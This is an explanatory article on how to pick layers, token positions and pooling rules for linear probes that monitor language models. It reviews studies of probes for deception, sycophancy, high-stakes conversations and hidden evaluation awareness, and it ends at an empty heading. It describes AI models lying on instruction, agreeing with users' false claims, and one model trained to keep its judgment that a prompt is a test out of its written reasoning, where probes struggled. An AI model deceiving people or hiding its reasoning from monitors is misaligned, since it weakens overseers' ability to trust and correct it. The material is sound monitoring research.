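# Choosing layers and token positions for linear probes on language models

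## What a probe reads and what has to be chosen

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text or image the network is processing, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is honest, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Training a probe doesn't change the network. Running one takes little extra compute because a language model already computes its activations to produce text, which is why monitoring has become one of the main uses of probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini models, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes trained to flag conversations that could lead to serious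 harm.

The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image networks. Probing a language model requires choosing a token position as well as a layer, because each layer produces a separate vector for every token.

### Layers, tokens and the grid

Those pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters long.

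Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. Each layer then applies two operations. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each token on its own. Neither operation replaces the vector it started from; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

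$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the vector once the attention output has joined it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each operation.)

An activation here is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Most probes take it from the residual stream, but some take it from a nearby point. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses each layer's output before it is added to the stream. Either way, the activations for one text form a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 80 layers produces a grid of 80,000 cells, each containing a vector of several thousand numbers.

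The attention term in the formula stops at token $i$. This is causal attention, and it means that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Changing "France" to "Spain" in the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." leaves every activation from "The" through "in" unchanged at all layers. A probe that reads the token "Paris" therefore cannot tell the true sentence from the false one. Only the activations at the last word and the full stop can differ between the two versions, so a probe could find the difference only there.

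Information in the grid moves upward through the layers and rightward to later tokens. At layer 10, a token can draw on earlier tokens' activations after layer 9, but not on those from any higher layer. Only the final token's activations can reflect the whole text. Whether they contain the relevant information depends on whether attention has carried it there, which varies with the model and the text.

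Causal attention also allows streaming, or scoring a text token by token while the model is still reading or writing it. Later tokens never change an activation the model has already computed, so a monitor doesn't need to rescore earlier tokens.

### From an activation to a score

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. A linear probe has one weight per entry, collected in a vector $w$, and one constant $b$. Its score is

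$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. For an activation of width 8,192, the probe has 8,192 weights and one constant. When there are more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and constant, and a softmax (which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1) replaces the sigmoid.

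There are two common ways to find $w$. One is logistic regression, which fits $w$ and $b$ to make the labels of a set of examples as probable as possible, with $y = 1$ for positive examples and $y = 0$ for negative ones. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $-\log \sigma(s)$ if the label is positive and $-\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ if it is negative. Each training step moves $w$ in the direction $(y - \sigma(s))\,x$, so an example that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently hardly changes $w$, while a confident mistake changes it a lot. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

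Overfitting is the more practical worry, since a probe can often separate a few hundred examples perfectly by chance in 8,192 dimensions. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to reduce it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method, which applies such a penalty, subtracts the average activation from every example, and then drops the constant $b$.

Difference of means needs no training loop. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative ones, and subtracts:

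$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score is again a weighted sum, and the researcher picks a cut-off for it, such as halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions on the same data. Suppose activations have two entries. Truth adds 1 to the first entry and falsehood subtracts 1 from it, while an unrelated feature, equally common in both classes, adds 2 to both entries or subtracts 2 from both. The unrelated feature cancels out in the averages, so difference of means returns (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. However, the unrelated feature still changes the resulting scores more than truth does. Logistic regression moves toward (1, −1), which removes the unrelated feature by subtracting the second entry from the first, but no longer points along truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, analyse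 this situation and propose multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each class. For new data that resemble the training data, this correction tilts the direction much as logistic regression does.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A monitor needs a threshold to act on a score. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above the threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share of positive examples that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. Kramár and colleagues, for example, pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two rates on a separate validation set, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

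AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose three positive texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 gives one false alarm and one miss. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only the miss but doesn't change the AUROC.

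AUROC can overstate how well a probe would work for monitoring, because most of it comes from thresholds with false-positive rates above 1%. Even at 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests would raise 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also report the share of positives that a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate, as do Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. An AUROC over whole texts measures something different from an AUROC over single tokens, even for the same probe.

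### Four choices that are easy to run together

A phrase like "a last-token probe" leaves a good deal open. Someone who sets up a probe decides four things, and they can come apart:

- which activations to store;
- which of them enter the training loss;
- which ones the probe scores at test time;
- which layers supply them.

In practice, the first decision is which activations to store, because using discarded ones later means running the model again. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so one activation vector takes about 16 KB at 2 bytes per number. Storing the activations at every layer and token of a 1,000-token text takes 80 × 8,192 × 1,000 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 GB, compared with about 4 KB for the text itself.

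| What the researcher keeps | Activations per text | One text | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 1 | 16 KB | 164 MB |
| One token, all 80 layers | 80 | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
| Every tenth token, one layer | 100 | 1.6 MB | 16 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 1,000 | 16 MB | 164 GB |
| Every token, all 80 layers | 80,000 | 1.3 GB | 13 TB |

Activations can be too large to probe in full, a problem that dates from the earliest work on probes. Alain and Bengio found that the early layers of one image network had a few million features each, so a single probe would take up gigabytes. They used a fixed random subset of the features instead. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that compression discards information, so the way a researcher compresses the activations limits what the results can support.

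Advice on whether to store activations varies with the number of layers a probe reads. Kramár and colleagues, who read one layer, recommend saving activations to disk because it lets them try new probe designs quickly. They contrast this with the advice of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who read many layers and prefer to regenerate the activations during training. A monitor in live use mostly avoids the need for storage because it can score each activation and then discard it.

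Researchers often deliberately score a probe one way in training and another way at test time. One design that Kramár and colleagues examine trains on the mean score over all the tokens of a text. At test time, it keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports the highest value of that average. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) trains some probes with one label per text and others with one label per token, then evaluates all of them token by token.

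The choice of layer is independent of all this. A researcher can fix one layer in advance, as Kramár and colleagues do with the layer halfway up the model. A researcher can also run a layer sweep, which means training one probe per layer and comparing the probes on held-out data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* fits a probe at each of its model's 80 layers for each of six training datasets, 480 probes in all. A single probe can also use activations from several layers at once.

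### Ways of choosing tokens

Most ways of choosing token positions fall into three regimes. In the *last-position regime*, the probe reads one activation per text, at the final token or another fixed position. In the *full-position regime*, it reads the activations of every token in the text or in a chosen span, such as the model's answer. In the *stochastic regime*, it reads a random subset of tokens, usually redrawn for each training example. A probe can instead read tokens at a fixed interval, called the *stride*. With a stride of 10, it reads every tenth token, or 100 activations from a 1,000-token text.

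A regime can describe training, testing or both. A probe trained only on final tokens can still score every token of a new text, because the activations at all positions have the same length as $w$. When a probe reads more than one token but must produce a single result, it needs a pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum, to combine the scores or the activations.

Even "the last token" can refer to different positions. Chat models wrap each message in a template of special markers, and Qwen3's template ends each prompt with a line break after the word "assistant". That line break is the same in every prompt, so any difference between prompts at that position must have arrived through attention. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead reads an earlier token, the last one of the answer option in the prompt. Marks and Tegmark read the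 punctuation mark that closes a statement, as do Zhang and McCoy (2026) in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probes read the final token, but some prompts end with the statement's full stop and others add "Answer:" after it.

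## The case for reading one chosen token

Researchers who probe for truthfulness most often read the final token of the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of how models encode the correctness of their own answers, gives the usual reason: attention lets this token draw on everything before it.

Another argument concerns the token itself. The residual stream at each position starts from the embedding of the token there, so activations at different words differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Marks and Tegmark ran into this when they plotted activations at the last word of true and false statements. The main axes of variation sometimes tracked the word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. They read the closing punctuation mark instead. When every text supplies the same token, its embedding $e$ is the same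 in every activation. Writing the activation as $x = e + h$, where $h$ is everything the layers have added, the probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot h + (w \cdot e + b)$$

The part in brackets is a constant, so only $h$ can separate one text from another.

Reading one token also saves most of the storage that reading them all would take. Discarding the other vectors loses less training data than it might seem, because tokens from one text share a topic, a style and usually a label. If any two readings from the same text have correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average, $n$ of them are worth about

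$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 tokens are worth about ten. One vector per text avoids this problem, and it also makes it safe to split the data at random into training and test sets. A researcher who reads several tokens per text has to keep them all on the same side of the split. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, took that precaution with multiple-choice questions, where they read one activation for each of the four options.

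### Which token to read

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and the model's answer begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The example comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Someone who wants to know whether the answer is correct could read any of these tokens:

| Position | In the example | Same token in every text? | Can reflect the answer? |
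|---|---|---|---|
| Turn boundary before the answer | The marker that closes the question, the role name, or the line break after it | Yes | No |
| End of the exact answer | The last token of "Hartford" | No | Yes |
| Closing punctuation | The full stop | Nearly always | Yes |
| End of the text | The last token the model writes | Only if it is an end marker | Yes |
| End of an appended question | The last token of, say, "Is this answer correct?" | Yes | Yes |

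A turn boundary before the answer suits labels about the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, and labels about what the model is about to do. Orgad and colleagues object to using it for error detection because a probe there cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the model gives both to the same question on different attempts. The exact answer is less practical to read because it must be located first. Orgad and colleagues define it as the tokens whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, and they used a language model with a few worked examples to find them. An appended question makes the model process extra tokens, and a later section on long inputs weighs this extra computation against the benefits.

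### Why a summary might be there

Access to the whole text is of little use unless models store information at these positions. Activation patching provides some of the evidence that they do. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. After each copy, they measured how far the model shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

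Three groups of activations had a large effect: those at the name of the city; those at the end of the prompt, where the model was already computing its answer; and those at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark infer that the third group stores whether the statement is true, and for this model they then read the activation at the full stop in layer 15. They add that the way the largest LLaMA model gathers information at punctuation depends more on context, so the full stop isn't an equally good choice for every model.

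Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model works out whether a sentence it has read is true because this helps it predict later text. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so recognising one false statement helps the model predict that more will follow. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. They also report supporting experiments on pretrained models. If this explanation is right, it suggests that training encourages a model to keep a summary of properties that help it predict later text, but not of every property a researcher might want to label.

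A model's upcoming choice is useful for later text, and there is more direct evidence that the model stores it at a boundary token. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open-weight models, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They ran each pair in both orders and copied the activations at the end-of-turn marker from one run into the other. This flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases.

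Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35. A linear probe could still read the model's preferences from the marker well beyond layer 35, so a probe can succeed at layers where the model no longer uses what the probe reads. In a smaller test on 200 prompts, the patch flipped about 84% of choices when both runs contained the same two tasks. It still flipped about 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so part of the stored information seems to have been little more than "pick the first" or "pick the second", rather than a preference for a particular task.

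Neighbouring boundary tokens can hold different information, so a researcher who treated them as interchangeable would be measuring two different things. Wong and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B science questions with four options and trained probes to predict which one the model would pick. Probes on the middle layers could already do this at the line break after the last option, before the words that ask for an answer. The researchers then shuffled the option letters, left the option texts in place, and tested the same probes without retraining them. The probes at the line break could still predict the position of the chosen option but not its letter, while those on late layers at the answer prompt could predict the letter but not the position.

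The position just before the reply seems to collect more information in deeper layers. Gemma's chat template places five tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, the last of which is a line break. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied these tokens, along with the pronouns "you" and "I", to see how Gemma-3-4B represents answering as itself, playing a role and writing a story. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few learned directions called features. After they filtered out features that didn't distinguish the three settings, 18 of the 108 that remained at layer 9 were at the final line break. The line break had 83 of 225 at layer 17 and 90 of 196 at layer 22.

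### How the positions compare

Orgad and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison for error detection. They let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets freely, labelled each answer as correct or not, and trained linear probes at several positions. They chose the best layer for each position on validation data. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and mathematics problems:

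| Token | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, pronouns | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, pronouns | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| One before last | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| End of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

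Probes that read the exact answer token score highest in every column, beating those that read the last generated token by 0.02 to 0.18. The token just after the exact answer did about as well, so small mistakes in locating the answer may not matter much. These results support reading one well-chosen token, but they count against taking the last one by default. They also weaken the argument for always reading the same word or symbol, because the exact answer is a different word each time. Some of its advantage could come from the word itself. If a model is usually wrong when it gives a certain answer, a probe can predict the label from that answer alone.

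The first column shows that on trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B's end-of-question token does better than one on its last generated token (0.76 against 0.71). The end-of-question token comes before the answer, so it can only reflect how likely the model is to get such a question right. The probe on the last generated token does worse even though that token can attend to both the end-of-question token and the answer.

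*Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a study of 12 models, found consistent trends across three token positions: the final token of the answer, the last token of the exact answer, and the token just before the exact answer. This makes it less likely that conclusions about how models encode truthfulness depend on the choice of token. The three positions may still differ in accuracy, since trends can agree even if one position scores higher throughout.

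When the label concerns the model's own preferences, probes on turn-boundary tokens work well, and it hardly matters which of those tokens is used. Gilg and colleagues turned the pairwise choices into a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained probes to predict the score from a prompt containing a single task. They evaluated the probes by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. On Gemma-3-27B, the correlations for the end-of-turn marker, the role name and the final line break were within about 0.01 of one another, and the correlation for the average activation over the task's own tokens was visibly lower. On Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the role name and line break did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker. They didn't test the average on Qwen, so the comparison with pooling rests on one model and one kind of pooling.

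The choice of layer made more difference than the choice of boundary token. On Gemma, the correlation rose from about 0.6 at layer 2 to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, where it peaked at about 0.83. With the final positions and layers, the probes reached 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen for tasks they had not been trained on.

Even the best token position can give a poor probe. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to keep that judgment out of its written reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, then applied ten linear probes at 11 positions, from the start of the user's message to 16 tokens into the reply. The strongest position was the end of the assistant header, the last piece of template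 before the model begins to reason. The best probe there had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four sets of prompts.

That median falls between two good scores and two that are close to guessing. The probe reached 0.850 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but only 0.527 and 0.512 on two sets of prompts designed to study awareness of testing. The score on the puzzles is hard to trust because each of those prompts opens with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.973.

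On WildChat, the same probe scored 0.499 at the last token of the user's message and 0.794 at the end of the assistant header. Only fixed template tokens lie between the two, so the later position adds no information about the prompt. The difference must come from what the model has computed by then, or from how well the model's representation there matches the probe. The score fell back to 0.51–0.54 between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

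Donnelly and colleagues fitted all ten probes on the original Qwen model, before it had learned to use the sign. The 0.661 therefore measures how well a probe fitted on the original model transfers to the altered one. A probe trained on the sign itself might score higher at the same token.

### Access is not storage

The last token can attend to all earlier tokens, but its activations need not retain all of their information. The model uses the top layer's output only to predict the next token, because there is no higher layer through which later tokens could read it. Later tokens can read the outputs of lower layers, so keeping other information there can help with later predictions.

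Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They froze several language models and trained a linear classifier on the final layer's output, using either the last token's vector or a combination of all the tokens' vectors. The tasks included using a short message to identify what a bank customer wants and predicting the next token of a simple story. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "learned weights" means an average in which training sets each position's weight.

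| Model | Banking: last token | Banking: mean | Banking: learned weights | Next token: last token | Next token: mean | Next token: learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.5 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 53.9 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.1 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 56.0 | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 61.0 | 89.2 |

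For Qwen2.5-14B, reading the last token scores 51 points lower than averaging over tokens when the task is to identify a banking customer's intent, but 37 points higher when it is to predict the next token. Learned weights score close to the better option on both tasks. When Ennadir and colleagues examined those weights in Mistral-7B, they were nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. The loss from reading only the last token varies a great deal between models, and for Mistral-7B it is only 13 points on the banking task.

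Ennadir and colleagues also show theoretically that if two inputs differ by at most $\epsilon$, the last token's vector can change by at most $K\epsilon$, and the mean of $n$ tokens by at most $K\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$, with the same $K$ in both. For 100 tokens, the limit for the mean is a tenth of the limit for the last token. This fits the idea that averaging smooths away detail that next-token prediction needs. But these are upper limits for a single-layer model, and the real changes may be far smaller. The limits also don't establish which information survives, so the measured accuracies are the better guide.

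The banking result may overstate the problem for probes. All of these classifiers read the top layer, where the last token is most specialised for prediction, whereas Gilg and colleagues found their plateau in the middle layers of Gemma. The base models had no chat training, so the last token of a banking message was ordinary text rather than a turn marker. Every classifier also trained for ten passes through the data at the same learning rate, so some of the gap may reflect slow training.

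Another of their experiments suggests that the last token works better when the text has a proper ending. They cut off inputs from HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a short passage, at different lengths. With Mistral-7B and a limit of 32 tokens, the last token scored 0.621 and the mean 0.702 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. At 64 tokens the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.770 and 0.769, and at 128 the last token was slightly ahead. The last token probably did worse at 32 tokens because that limit often cut passages off mid-sentence, leaving an arbitrary word at the end.

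The banking and preference studies reach opposite conclusions about averaging, but their probes predicted different things. Gilg and colleagues predicted how much a chat model favours a task, using activations from the point where the model is about to respond. Ennadir and colleagues predicted the subject of a message, which there is little reason to expect the model to encode again at the final word.

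## The case for reading every token and pooling the scores

A probe can score the activation at every token, with a pooling rule combining the scores into one. Evidence then counts wherever it appears, even if the model hasn't gathered it at one position.

Averaging also reduces noise. A token's score depends partly on the word at that position, regardless of the text's label. A probe for dangerous situations might give "emergency" a high score even in "emergency exit". Averaging evens out these effects, but the benefit levels off because scores within a text are correlated. At a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging over 1,000 tokens removes hardly more noise than averaging over 100.

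Averaging also shrinks the evidence if only a few tokens carry it. If one token in 100 scores 4 points higher because of something dangerous in the text, the mean rises by only 0.04. The best pooling rule therefore depends on how widely the evidence is spread across the tokens.

### The pooling rules

The score at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens is $s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$. The table applies each rule to a six-token text with the scores −2, −1, 3, 4, −1 and −3.

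| Rule | Pooled score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −3 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | 0 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means, width $T$ | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} s_{i+k}$ | 3.5 for $T = 2$ |
| Softmax, temperature $\phi$ | $\sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}}\, s_t$ | 3.67 for $\phi = 1$ |
| Attention, query $q$ | $\sum_t \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}\, s_t$ | Depends on $q$ |

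If positive scores mean danger, this text looks safe by its last-token score and clearly dangerous by its maximum score, while its mean score is exactly at the threshold. All three results come from the same probe weights.

Taking the maximum score lets one high-scoring token determine the score for the whole text. This suits evidence contained in a single word, but a long harmless text is more likely to include a token that scores high by chance. Averaging the scores over a rolling window before taking the maximum gives an isolated spike less weight than a phrase whose tokens all score high.

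Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens get more weight, and the temperature controls how much more. The pooled score approaches the maximum as the temperature falls towards zero and the mean as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues chose, the pooled score in the example is 1.41 instead of 3.67.

Attention pooling learns a second vector, the query $q$, which determines the weight given to each token's score, while $w$ determines the score itself. If $q \cdot x_t$ is the same at every token, the pooled score is the mean of the token scores. If $q \cdot x_t$ is 2 at the third token of the example and 0 at the others, the third token gets about 60% of the weight and the pooled score is 1.55.

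The research group EleutherAI extends this design with several queries, called heads, and sums their outputs. Its probe also includes a learned preference for earlier or later positions. Kramár and colleagues use several heads too, but they first pass each activation through a small neural network, so the scores they pool are no longer linear in the activations.

All of these rules allow streaming. Kramár and colleagues point out that attention pooling doesn't require a new softmax over the whole text after each token, and they give an algorithm that takes little compute. The numerator and denominator of the weighted average are both sums over tokens, so each new token adds one term to each sum.

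In training, the pooling rule determines which tokens the probe learns from. If the loss applies to the mean score, each step moves $w$ along the average activation of the text. If it applies to the maximum, the step uses only the activation of the top-scoring token. (Researchers can also apply a loss at each token, which a later section covers.)

Probes can perform worse when the scoring rule changes after training. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when scored by the maximum over tokens instead of the last token's score, losing up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. Switching to the mean made no significant difference. None of these directions was trained with the maximum, so the result is better evidence against mixing rules than against the maximum itself.

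### Pooling vectors or pooling scores

A researcher can pool the activations into one vector and score that, or score each activation and pool the scores. For the mean of a linear probe, the two give the same number:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (w \cdot x_t + b)$$

The same holds for any weighted average whose weights add up to 1. This is why *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) can define attention pooling as an average of vectors, while McKenzie and colleagues define it as an average of scores. The order does matter if you apply the sigmoid before averaging. In the six-token example, the sigmoid of the mean score is 0.5, but the mean of the six sigmoids is 0.44.

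Taking the maximum before scoring can give a very different result from taking it after. The maximum of several vectors usually means the largest value of each entry separately. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe has weights (1, −1) and no constant. The tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0. Neither token had that activation, and where the probe's weight is negative, the largest entry is the strongest evidence against the label.

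"Max pooling" can refer to two methods. McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum of the scores, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim pool the vectors before applying their linear probes.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared all six rules in the table on one task, detecting conversations in which a mistake or misuse could cause serious harm. They read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and used a 40-token window for the rolling means.

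The training data were synthetic. GPT-4o invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages that people in those situations might send. One high-stakes text is a complaint about negligence at a construction site, and one low-stakes text is a complaint about an endless debate over where to have dinner. The 8,000 texts varied in language, tone and style, and ranged from about 20 to 200 words. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out texts with ambiguous labels and those in which particular words gave away the label.

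They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. Such tests are called out-of-distribution because the data differ from those used in training:

| Test set | Material | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful output | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving software tools | 734 |
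| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 604 |
| Mental Health | Statements about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

GPT-4o labelled these texts as well, and half of each set was high-stakes. Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95, but softmax scored slightly higher on the final test sets. Using the last token consistently gave poor results. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means performed nearly as well as the best methods on the doctor–patient conversations, where a few specific words may determine the label, but that is the smallest test set.

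McKenzie and colleagues attribute this ranking to the label, which often depends on context from the whole conversation. The choice of layer may also have affected the ranking. They chose layer 31 using an early probe design and kept it for every rule, but a last-token probe might do better at a different layer. In the preference study by Gilg and colleagues, probes on the end-of-turn marker did best at 42% to 56% of the way through the model, slightly deeper than the 39% that McKenzie and colleagues used.

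Even when a probe reads every token, one part of a text can still dilute another. When a prompt contained a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona followed by a request for instructions on harassing people in the street, the harmless request lowered the attention probe's score. None of the probes was accurate enough to be used alone, either. The best one caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues used as a monitor.

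### Deception and sycophancy

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is one of the best-known studies of deception probes, and it also averages over a response. Each training pair contains the same true statement from the assistant, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement is cut short, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

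The probe is a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, trained on every token of the shortened response at layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B. To judge a new response, it scores every token and averages the scores. The two responses in each training pair have identical words, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction through attention. That difference can appear at every token of the response, so averaging is a natural choice.

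Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused this design on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and applied the same methods to high-stakes conversations and sycophancy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on out-of-distribution data, with these AUROCs:

| Test set | Last token, difference of means | Last token, logistic regression | Mean, difference of means | Mean, logistic regression | Attention |
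|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception: Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.554 | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes: Anthropic HH-RLHF | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic claims | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On high-stakes conversations, all three probes that read every token beat both last-token probes, consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' findings. For deception, the result depends on the fitting method. Switching from the last token to the mean raises logistic regression from 0.554 to 0.706 on Roleplaying but slightly lowers difference of means.

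The ranking reverses for sycophancy because the evidence can lie in a single number. Suppose a user who introduces himself as a maths professor claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model believes. The sycophantic reply is "I think 18 - 12 = 5." and the honest one is "I think 18 - 12 = 6." The replies differ only in the number near the end, and taking the mean dilutes that difference with tokens that are the same in both. Attention pooling can learn to give that number more weight. In one example from the training domains, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

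Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer using a mean-pooled probe, which if anything favours mean pooling, so the last token's better result on sycophancy is more convincing. The difference also matters for monitoring, because at a 1% false-positive rate on the arithmetic claims, the last-token difference-of-means probe caught 20% of sycophantic replies, and no other probe caught more than about 5%. However, some replies in the training data agree with a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check how well the probes separate these from sycophantic replies, so the scores may partly reflect agreement of any kind.

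### Topics in single sentences

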